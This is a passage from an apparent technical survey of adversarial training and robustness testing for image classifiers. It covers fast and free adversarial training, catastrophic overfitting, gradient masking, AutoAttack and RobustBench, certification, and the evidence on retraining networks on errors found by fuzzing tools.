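Most of that cost comes from the attack steps, so the obvious saving is to take fewer of them. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, gets the gradients for the image and for the weights from the same backward pass:

1. Compute both gradients on the current altered batch.
2. Move the perturbation by a full step of $\epsilon$ along the sign of the image gradient and clip it to the budget.
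3. Update the weights with the other gradient.
4. Repeat on the same batch, for example eight times, then move to the next batch and start from the last perturbation.

To keep the total cost near that of ordinary training, the developer makes an eighth as many passes through the data.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) suspected that this works mainly because each search starts from a perturbation other than zero. In *Fast is better than free* they returned to FGSM, which most researchers had stopped using for training, and added a random start. For a budget of 8/255, the program changes each pixel value by a random amount within the budget, takes one gradient step of 10/255, and clips the total change to the budget. One pass through the data takes about as much computation as two passes of ordinary training.

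The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was measured against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. All runs used two general speed-ups: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
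| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, eight repeats | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues say fast training is as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with Mądry and colleagues' original 45.8%, but when Wong and colleagues ran PGD training with the same speed-ups, it scored nearly five points higher than fast training.

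Fast training reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, while Mądry and colleagues' original training code took 83 hours on the same hardware. With the two general speed-ups, PGD training also reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so the faster attack accounts for a factor of less than three. Most of the rest comes from making 10 or 15 passes through the data instead of 205.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, fast training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours, while free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours. Fast training's clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

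FGSM is a weak attack, so Wong and colleagues checked whether networks trained on it were actually robust. They tested small MNIST networks with a method that proves whether any error exists within the budget. At a budget of 0.1, it verified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Such exact checks were too slow for larger budgets or for colour photographs.

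*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the search for adversarial examples with a penalty on the network's response to changes of size $\epsilon$ in the directions it amplifies most strongly. The method works out these directions from the pattern of active units, without computing a gradient for the image. The penalty covers only a fixed set of directions, so its usefulness depends on whether they include the ones an attacker would use.

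### How single-step training fails

Two of the networks in Wong and colleagues' table had 0% accuracy on PGD images, although both had trained on adversarial examples throughout. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same result with FGSM training. One of their CIFAR-10 networks was 87.4% accurate on unaltered images, 90.9% on FGSM images and 0.0% on PGD images.

Label leaking explains this odd rise in accuracy under attack. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the pattern it adds contains information about that label. A single step produces a narrow range of patterns, and the network can learn to recognise them, much as the linear classifier learned that a dark pixel value meant "cat". It then does well on FGSM images for a reason unrelated to robustness. Using the network's predicted label in the attack instead of the true one removes the direct leak, but the range of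 patterns stays narrow.

Wong and colleagues named the second failure catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well at first, then robustness to PGD disappears within one or two passes through the training data (epochs). Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who monitored only FGSM would have seen an improvement.

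Until then FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, and PGD's average loss was never more than 5% higher. FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how linear it was by computing the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which is 1 for a linear function and about 0 for unrelated directions. The cosine fell sharply during the collapse. The network had become so curved around each image that one gradient step no longer led to a high loss, which is a form of gradient masking. Training then used only easy examples, so nothing pushed the network to undo the change. Even a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters could collapse this way.

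Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Early stopping.** Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped when accuracy suddenly dropped. This rescued the run without a random start, but only at 38.9% robust accuracy, and with 14 points less clean accuracy.
- **A random start.** This helps at moderate budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it raised the largest budget that worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Longer training can also bring the collapse back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70. That work instead uses earlier adversarial perturbations as starting points.
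- **A few batches of PGD.** *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switches to PGD briefly whenever a collapse begins. FGSM training without a random start then recovered each time and ended up robust.
- **GradAlign.** Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty that keeps the cosine high, so that the loss stays nearly linear within the budget. This prevented the collapse even at large budgets and came close to training with ten-step PGD. It requires extra computation, because training must differentiate the gradient itself.

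Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that it exposes the network to perturbations throughout the budget, whereas plain FGSM always changes each value by the full amount. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to the full amount during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so varying the size of the changes wasn't essential. They argue instead that a random start followed by clipping makes the average perturbation smaller, about 7/255 rather than 8/255, and that FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. When they stopped both early, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% for FGSM with a random start.

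Wong and colleagues concluded that developers don't need strong attacks during training. This is roughly true at 8/255, but the gap between fast training and PGD training widens at larger budgets. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% robust accuracy from fast training with early stopping and 30.7% from ten-step PGD. Models trained with PGD can also lose robustness late in training, though this loss, called robust overfitting, is gradual.

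### Training on examples made against other models

Both failures happen because the network being trained also supplies the gradients for the attack. It can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by making its own gradients useless. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes some of the examples from elsewhere:

1. Train several ordinary networks and freeze their weights.
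2. For each batch, choose one of the frozen networks or the network in training.
3. Make adversarial examples against the chosen network, usually with a single gradient step.
4. Update only the network in training.

The network can't weaken attacks from a frozen model, so it has to learn to classify those examples correctly. The examples also resemble those an attacker without access to the network's weights would produce using a surrogate model. But the frozen models never change, so their examples have the same weakness as a fixed set of errors. Mądry and colleagues report that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way when the attacker can read the weights.

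PGD training also protects well against transferred examples, without using frozen models. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images and 86.0% of images altered by running PGD on an ordinary network of the same design. Their FGSM-trained network correctly labelled only 56.5% under the same kind of attack. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 64.2% on examples made on another PGD-trained network, a kind that training against frozen ordinary networks would not include.

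## How can a gain in robustness be tested?

Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network resisted examples transferred from an ordinary network far better than it resisted PGD run on its own weights. The apparent gain from one round of retraining depends just as much on which altered inputs the developer uses to measure it. There are four options, from the weakest test to the strongest:

1. Rerun the errors. Give the retrained classifier the same inputs it has just trained on.
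2. Use held-out errors. Run the same generator on new seed inputs, still against the old classifier, and keep the results out of training.
3. Attack afresh. Run the search again, this time against the retrained classifier.
4. Attack adaptively. Study how the defence works and design an attack to defeat it.

The figures in the next table are invented. Suppose a developer runs PGD on a photograph classifier, collects errors from 5,000 training images and retrains on them once.

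| Test (invented figures) | Accuracy of old classifier | Accuracy of retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the 5,000 errors | 0% | 99% |
| Held-out errors from 1,000 test images | 0% | 85% |
| Fresh PGD attack on 1,000 test images | 2% | 4% |
| Adaptive attack on 1,000 test images | 0% | 1% |

In the fresh attack, an attacker who can read the retrained classifier's weights still gets a wrong label for 96% of images. The rerun alone would suggest that retraining had fixed almost everything.

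### Memorised answers

If a repaired program passes the tests that exposed its bug, that is real evidence that the repair worked. In *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue that the same isn't true of neural networks. They built CLOVER, which generates inputs that a network gets wrong so that the network can be retrained on them. Retraining shows the network each of these inputs with the right answer, and networks can memorise their training data. The retrained network may therefore pass simply by recalling the answers, which would give developers "a false sense of robustness".

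Retesting the network on the adversarial examples used to retrain it is still worthwhile, because it can reveal a problem with the training. If the network gets many of them wrong, it hasn't even fitted its training data, and the developer should look for wrong labels or train for longer.

### Held-out errors from the old classifier

To measure CLOVER's benefit, Wang and colleagues used 20,000 FGSM and PGD images made from test images not used in retraining, so a network can't pass by memorizing individual answers. But they made these images by attacking the network as it was before retraining, so the test is a transfer attack with the old network as the surrogate. It estimates how well the new network resists an attacker who has only the old version, which is a realistic threat if the old version was public. It can't reveal weak points that retraining has created or moved.

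The old network is also a poor baseline if the test set contains only its own errors, because it scores zero by construction and almost any other network will look better. One of Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks would have scored about 80% on a held-out set of a slightly larger network's errors without training on any of them. A developer can allow for this by retraining a control network without the errors and comparing it with the network retrained on them.

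### A fresh attack on the retrained classifier

Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran the held-out test and the fresh attack on the same network. After they added 50,000 DeepFool images to the CIFAR-10 training set and retrained, the network labelled 90.13% of 10,000 held-out DeepFool images correctly. But a fresh DeepFool attack on the retrained network succeeded on 99% of images, the same as before retraining. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, accuracy on held-out images was 90.8% and the fresh attack's success rate was 99%.

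The 99% doesn't prove that retraining achieved nothing, because DeepFool has no limit on the size of its changes and would fool a much more robust network almost as often. For such attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends reporting the size of the changes rather than the success rate. Thakur and colleagues also tried an attack with a fixed $L_\infty$ limit, and its success rate fell from 82% to 13% after retraining. However, that attack adds the same pattern to every image, which is a much narrower search than PGD.

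A fresh attack can also make the classifier look more robust than it is if the same attack supplied the training data. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network can overfit to one attack, and catastrophic overfitting to FGSM is an extreme case. After Sarkar and colleagues retrained a classifier on images from Square Attack, their own attack, RLAB, still fooled it 97.8% of the time. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) has a better design, retraining networks on the output of a test generator and then attacking them with PGD.

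### Gradient masking

A gradient attack can fail because the classifier makes no errors within the perturbation budget, or because the gradients don't lead the attack to the errors that exist. The second case is called gradient masking, and a network can cause it just by being very confident. Suppose a network's raw scores for three labels are 10, 8 and 4, and the first label is correct. That label gets a probability of 88%, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change the label it gives any image, so every adversarial example remains. But the probability of the correct label is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction in which to change the image.

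In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a CIFAR-10 network in which almost every entry of the gradient vanished in this way. The network was 79.7% accurate under a version of PGD that used the ordinary loss, but only 40.2% under a more varied set of attacks.

Masking was common in early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255.

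Several of the defeated defences preprocessed the image in a way that left no usable gradient. For example, a defence might round every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to the image then usually doesn't alter the rounded image, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the preprocessing normally on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, computing the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough for an attack with many steps. Against defences that made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

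They also listed five signs of masking:

- FGSM finds more errors than PGD.
- Black-box attacks find more errors than white-box attacks.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't produce more errors.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images.

Each of these should be impossible if the gradient attack works properly. For example, an attacker who has the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker with no size limit could replace a picture of a cat with a photograph of a dog.

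The absence of all five signs doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network.

### Attacks designed for one defence

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with results against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen of these defences and defeated every one. In most cases they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended baseline model. The original tests had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

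The attacks that worked were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues looked for a loss function that rises only when the attack gets closer to success, and then followed its gradient. Where the gradient was useless, they sometimes switched to a black-box search. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

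Retraining alone adds no components for an attacker to get around, so an adaptive attack would mostly involve trying other loss functions, targeting each wrong label in turn, and adding steps and restarts until doing so reveals no more errors. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that doubling the number of steps makes no difference. The failure of a determined attack is the best evidence of robustness short of a proof, but the strength of that evidence depends on the attacker's skill.

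### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and two experts may get different results on the same network. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, is a fixed alternative with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks in order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss. This version of PGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point it has found.
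2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB, a gradient-based search for the smallest change that causes an error, also aimed at nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, the random search, with 5,000 queries.

The loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic, untargeted form, with $Z_y$ for the correct label's raw score and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

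$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}} .$$

For scores of 10, 8 and 4 this gives $-2/6 \approx -0.33$, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change the result. Scaling up a network's scores therefore isn't enough to hide its errors from this attack.

The table shows why testing with four attacks is better than testing with one. It gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255. The first is a released version of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, and the second is a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues. The third uses k-winners-take-all, in which each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the image make the scores jump.

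| Attack | PGD training | Pang and colleagues | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.3% |
| Designers' own test | 47.0% | 31.4% | 52.4% |
| Auto-PGD, ordinary loss | 44.8% | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 44.3% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| All four together | 44.0% | 0.0% | 18.5% |

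On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient attacks give similar results and the black-box attack finds fewer errors, as expected. On Pang and colleagues' network, changing the attack's loss function lowers accuracy from 89.5% to zero. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB finds no errors. Square Attack, which is black-box, finds more errors there than any gradient attack, which is one of the signs of gradient masking. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one of 49 networks, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

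*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on this test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used robustness benchmark. *RobustBench* fixes the budgets at 8/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm or 0.5 in the $L_2$ norm for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm for ImageNet. Entrants need a public paper and must share their network's weights so that the organisers can run AutoAttack. The rules exclude classifiers that have generally zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such features often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test handles them reliably.

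AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once on the k-winners-take-all network, the network's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish. The leaderboard also accepts results from outside attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack is a very thorough fresh attack, but it doesn't change to suit the defence, and Croce and Hein call it a minimal test.

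### Robust accuracy at every budget

Testing at a single budget can hide what retraining has done. If retraining has only moved a classifier's boundary slightly past a set of nearby errors, robust accuracy may rise a lot at 1/255 and not at all at 8/255. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed measuring the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. They combine several minimum-change attacks and build the curve from the smallest successful change for each image, in each of four norms: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, $L_1$ (the sum of all the changes) and $L_0$ (the number of values changed).

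The choice of perturbation budget affected how defences ranked. Of 20 CIFAR-10 defences ranked with AutoAttack at a range of $L_2$ budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places in the $L_\infty$ norm. However, only one pair of defences swapped places above the standard $L_\infty$ budget, so most of that reshuffling apparently happens at smaller budgets.

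The developer also limits the search in advance to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. A longer search can lower the curve but not raise it, so if a new classifier's curve after 4,000 passes is below the old one's after 12,000, the developer can reject the new classifier without searching further.

At the standard $L_2$ budget, the largest set of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out networks, and robust accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack. At the standard $L_\infty$ budget, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 points. The new sets contain only white-box gradient attacks, so masked gradients can make them all fail at once. A developer who suspects masking still needs Square Attack or another black-box search.

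### Certificates

Because attacks can miss errors, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the label the classifier gives an input. The share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly labeled is a lower bound. For one MNIST network trained for certification, the proofs covered 93.32% of test images at a budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein measured 93.96% under AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. The bounds are rarely this close, because certification often fails on inputs that are safe.

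Exact calculations can also check whether an attack is reliable. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) computed the smallest change that would make a small network misclassify each image. Adversarial training raised this minimum from 0.039 to 0.165 on average, although it fell for several images. The true minimum was 12% smaller than the change found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, both with and without adversarial training. The attack therefore slightly overestimated the robustness of both networks, but adversarial training did not make it less accurate.

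Such calculations are too slow for large networks, and most faster proofs work well only on networks designed or trained for them. Randomised smoothing scales better. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. With high statistical confidence, that label stays the same for all changes to the input up to a certain size. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), changes of that size are typically too small for people to notice, and the method takes a lot of computation. Like any certificate, it covers only the inputs it was computed for. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof for every test image therefore guarantees nothing about the next image a user submits.

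## Does one round of retraining on found errors help?

A classifier retrained on a batch of its own errors nearly always becomes more accurate on similar inputs, often by tens of percentage points. There is far less evidence that it becomes harder to fool. Most researchers have measured accuracy on clean inputs or on held-out inputs that fooled the old classifier, and very few have reported how often a new attack on the retrained classifier succeeds.

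### Early reports of improvement

Pei and colleagues, who introduced DeepXplore in 2017, retrained networks on 100 error-causing inputs and reported higher accuracy. In their paper on RobOT, Wang and colleagues pointed out that evaluations of this kind measure accuracy on ordinary validation data. That isn't one of the four tests of robustness, since a network can get better at unaltered inputs and stay just as easy to attack. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2025) reports that retraining on images made by blending different classes inside a generative model can improve classification accuracy, which isn't one of the four tests either.

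Tian and colleagues used DeepTest to add artificial fog to road images, then retrained a steering network on some of these images together with the original training data. On foggy images kept out of retraining, the network's mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10. Taking square roots, its typical steering error fell by about a quarter. The network predicts a steering angle, so this is a test of regression rather than classification. The fog also came from a fixed filter, not from a search for inputs the network gets wrong. Foggy images may also be an easy case, because they share one visible cause of failure.

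Durán and colleagues also used a held-out test, an equal mixture of unaltered images and FGSM images made before retraining. Their best traffic-sign network scored 96.7% on it, so it must have labelled at least 93.4% of the altered signs correctly, even if it got every unaltered one right. For natural scenes, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 43%. However, both retraining and testing used only FGSM. A network can do very well on FGSM images and still misclassify every PGD image, as one of Mądry and colleagues' networks did.

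### Large gains on images from the same generator

The biggest reported gains come from *FuzzInsight*, in which Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) ran coverage-guided fuzzing on four image classifiers. They started from every test image that a classifier labelled correctly and altered it with effects such as fog, rain, blur and brightness changes. They ran separate searches with seven coverage measures and collected about 1.5 million errors in total. They then retrained each classifier on the errors found with one measure alone, without the original training data, and tested it on errors found with the others.

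The table shows the share of these held-out errors that the classifiers labelled correctly. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| SVHN | 7.1% | 68.6% |
| German traffic signs | 1.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 85.4% |

On average, the gain was 77.5 points, and accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.4 points. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that retraining made the classifiers much more robust without harming them.

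The held-out images, though, were made with the same alterations as the training images, and largely from the same photographs. All the searches drew on one pool of seed photographs. On CIFAR-100, a search could find errors from as many as 99.4% of the pool, and any two searches that did so would share at least 98.8% of it. A network might therefore train on a foggy copy of a photograph, with its correct label, and be tested on a blurred copy of the same photograph. It could do well either by learning to handle fog and blur or by memorising the photographs. This test is stronger than retesting on the same errors but weaker than a held-out test with new seeds.

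The check on clean accuracy has a related weakness. The seeds were the test images that the network already classified correctly, and retraining used altered copies of them with their correct labels, so the network was unlikely to start getting them wrong. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by more than 3.6 points. This gain must come from images that were never seeds, because the network had already classified every seed correctly. But the 7,400 seeds also gave a network trained on 40,000 photographs many new ones, and new photographs usually raise accuracy even without added fog.

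Results were much worse when Vekariya and colleagues picked seeds with the method of an older tool, TensorFuzz. That method keeps returning to recently altered images, so it found errors from only 7% of the seeds on average. Retraining on those errors lowered clean accuracy by 21 points on average and by 43 points on CIFAR-100. The gain on held-out CIFAR-100 errors was about 24 points, compared with 84 for a method that limits how often the search can return to each seed. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that errors from varied seeds make better training data. That is plausible, especially when a developer retrains on the errors alone, with no other data to preserve what the network learned earlier. But if the gains came partly from memorizing photographs, a network that had seen fewer of the test photographs would also do worse. Fuzzing the retrained networks again, starting from photographs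 outside the seed pool, would separate the two explanations.

Vekariya and colleagues wanted to measure robustness to weather and camera effects, and they deliberately set no $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ limit on the changes. Even a perfect result in their test would not show how robust the networks are to a PGD attack within 8/255.

### When retraining lowers accuracy

Retraining can also make a classifier worse on ordinary images. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, introduced DeepWalk, which uses a generative model to change features such as a dog's pose without changing the image's correct label. They retrained the same type of network, ResNet-50, on the errors that DeepWalk and four other tools had found. The ImageNet experiments used 100,000 reduced-size images from 100 classes. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images.

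| Source of the added errors | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | 93.77% | 76.15% |
| DeepWalk | 94.07% | 83.28% |
| DeepHunter | 93.86% | 78.86% |
| TensorFuzz | 93.83% | 78.32% |
| DeepSmart | 93.73% | 72.90% |
| DeepTest | 93.24% | 72.16% |

DeepWalk found far more errors than the other tools did. Retraining on a random 7,000 of them, about as many as DeepHunter found, still raised ImageNet accuracy to 80.75%.

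Yuan and colleagues attribute the drops in accuracy to altered images that no longer match their labels. DeepSmart distorts an image region by region, and DeepTest may apply several geometric changes to the same image until it is hard to recognise. Wrong labels certainly do harm, but they don't seem to explain all of the losses. DeepSmart did slightly better on two automatic scores of how closely the altered images resemble real ones than DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, whose images raised accuracy. DeepTest found only 614 errors in the ImageNet network, and adding that many images to 100,000 seems unlikely to lower accuracy by four points, even if all 614 had the wrong label.

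The comparison also lacks a control network retrained the same way without the errors, so part of each change may come from the extra training. On CIFAR-10 the differences are tiny, and DeepSmart's drop in accuracy is only four test images in 10,000. These figures are all for unaltered images, so even DeepWalk's gain of seven points is not evidence of robustness.

### Errors found by a different search

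A developer can't know which attack someone will use, so it matters whether training on images from one attack protects against others. Sarkar and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network for five more passes on images from one of three black-box attacks: RLAB, Square Attack, and SimBA, which tries changing an image along one direction at a time. They then measured how often images from the other two attacks fooled the network.

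| Attack in the test | Retrained on SimBA | Retrained on Square Attack | Retrained on RLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | not given | 99.8% | 7.8% |
| Square Attack | 55.8% | not given | 51.6% |
| RLAB | 88.6% | 97.8% | not given |

Training on Square Attack's images left the network almost completely vulnerable to the other two attacks. Training on RLAB's images worked better, but Square Attack still succeeded about half the time.

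These figures are hard to interpret. Sarkar and colleagues' descriptions leave it unclear whether the test was a fresh attack on the retrained network or a held-out test on 1,000 examples generated from test images. They also don't give the error rates before retraining, so the figures don't show how many errors retraining removed. The pattern also varies across datasets. On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories, a network retrained on Square Attack's images had an error rate of 2.2% under SimBA, compared with 99.8% on CIFAR-10.

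A simpler measurement on the same two datasets gives a clearer result. Sarkar and colleagues ran a new attack on the retrained networks, apparently with RLAB itself, and needed more steps and larger changes to cause an error than before retraining. This is a real gain in robustness, though perhaps only against the attack that supplied the training images.

They also tested retrained networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. These corruptions were not chosen to fool the networks being tested. The retrained ResNet-50's average error rate was 6 points higher on these images than on clean ones, compared with 13 points for a network trained with AugMix, a method that mixes several altered versions of each training image. RLAB's main distortion is random noise, which CIFAR-10-C also includes, so the retrained network had already trained on some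 similar distortions.

In the RobOT experiments, Wang and colleagues tested every retrained network on a fixed held-out set for each dataset, made up of 10,000 images from each of two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD. Retraining on images from coverage-guided tools raised accuracy on this set by an average of 31 points for DLFuzz, 48 for DeepXplore and 53 for ADAPT. So retraining on errors from a test generator can improve accuracy on images from gradient attacks, at least when the attacker has access only to the network from before retraining.

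In the opposite direction, networks retrained on FGSM and PGD images correctly labelled 72% to 80% of the three tools' images on MNIST, the easier dataset, but only 14% to 19% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples from attacks alone are not varied enough for retraining. A network will usually face more kinds of error than its developers collected, so the CIFAR-10 figures are a better guide to what one round achieves than the much higher scores on errors from the source used for retraining.

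### Choosing which errors to train on

A search may find far more errors than a developer wants to train on, and software-testing researchers have proposed several ways to pick the most useful ones. The oldest is to select them by neuron coverage, on the theory that inputs that activate more of the network expose more of its faults.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this theory on 100 networks. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack and a third gradient-based method. They then retrained each network separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, running one round of retraining per attack. This produced 75 retrained networks and took more than 6,100 GPU hours. They measured each network's coverage in eight ways and its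 robustness with two kinds of score. The CLEVER score estimates how much an image can change before an error becomes possible. The Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

They compared the measures with Kendall's $\tau$, which considers every pair of networks and asks whether the one with higher coverage also has the higher robustness score:

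$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

$\tau$ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For neuron coverage and CLEVER, $\tau$ was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 64% of pairs. Dong and colleagues also compared the gain in coverage from the added errors with the gain in robustness from retraining. They found no significant positive correlation for any of the eight measures.

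This is good evidence against using coverage to choose training data, but it doesn't show that retraining fails, because the correlation would also be zero if every network had gained the same amount of robustness. Neither score involves an attack, so the study used none of the four tests, and both scores can differ a good deal from a network's robustness to an actual attack.

Later studies found the same about coverage. In Vekariya and colleagues' experiments, the seven measures led to similar gains after retraining, although a search took about two hours with the fastest and more than two days with the slowest. Durán and colleagues sorted their retraining images by neuron coverage and by surprise adequacy, which measures how much an input's neuron outputs differ from those for the training data. With the configuration they recommend, traffic-sign accuracy reached 93.6% with random order,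 92.7% with neuron coverage, which took over three hours to calculate, and 95.3% with the better of two surprise measures. When they retrained from scratch, accuracy was 96.6% with random order and 96.7% with the best measure.

Other methods look at the network's output instead of its neurons. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, rank inputs by the Gini index of the probabilities $p_i$,

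$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2 ,$$

which is highest when the network is least sure. Probabilities of 50% and 50% give 0.5, while 90% and 10% give 0.18. Feng and colleagues designed this to save human effort: people label the most doubtful inputs first, because those are most likely to be errors. They found that inputs at the top of this ranking raised a retrained network's accuracy more than inputs chosen by coverage.

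DeepGini's ranking is less suitable for adversarial examples. Their labels usually come from the seed, so ranking them saves no labelling effort. An error just over the boundary, with 49% on the correct label and 51% on a wrong one, gets an index of 0.50, but its loss is only 0.71. An error with 1% on the correct label and 99% on a wrong one gets an index of only 0.02, but its loss is 4.6. DeepGini therefore puts the errors with the highest loss, which the classifier would learn most from, at the bottom of the list.

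RobOT selects errors by how much higher the loss could go on nearby inputs. In one version, it divides the range of this measure into equal sections and draws the same number of errors at random from each. Wang and colleagues report larger gains than with DeepGini in almost every comparison. They also used the measure to guide the search for errors. After 20 minutes of searching and one round of retraining, accuracy on the fixed FGSM and PGD set rose by an average of 51 points over four datasets. With ADAPT, which found about 30% more errors, it rose by 34 points.

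DeepGini turned out to be easy to beat. A different Wang and colleagues, who developed CLOVER, compared RobOT's selection method with random choice from the same pool of errors, and the two improved robust accuracy by similar amounts. That isn't very surprising, since RobOT's method is also a random draw, only spread more evenly. CLOVER's own measure did better. It makes several copies of an error with small random changes and averages the probability that the network gives to the same wrong label. If three copies get 90%, 11% and 70%, the error scores 0.57. A high score means that the error lies well inside a region where the network gives that wrong label.

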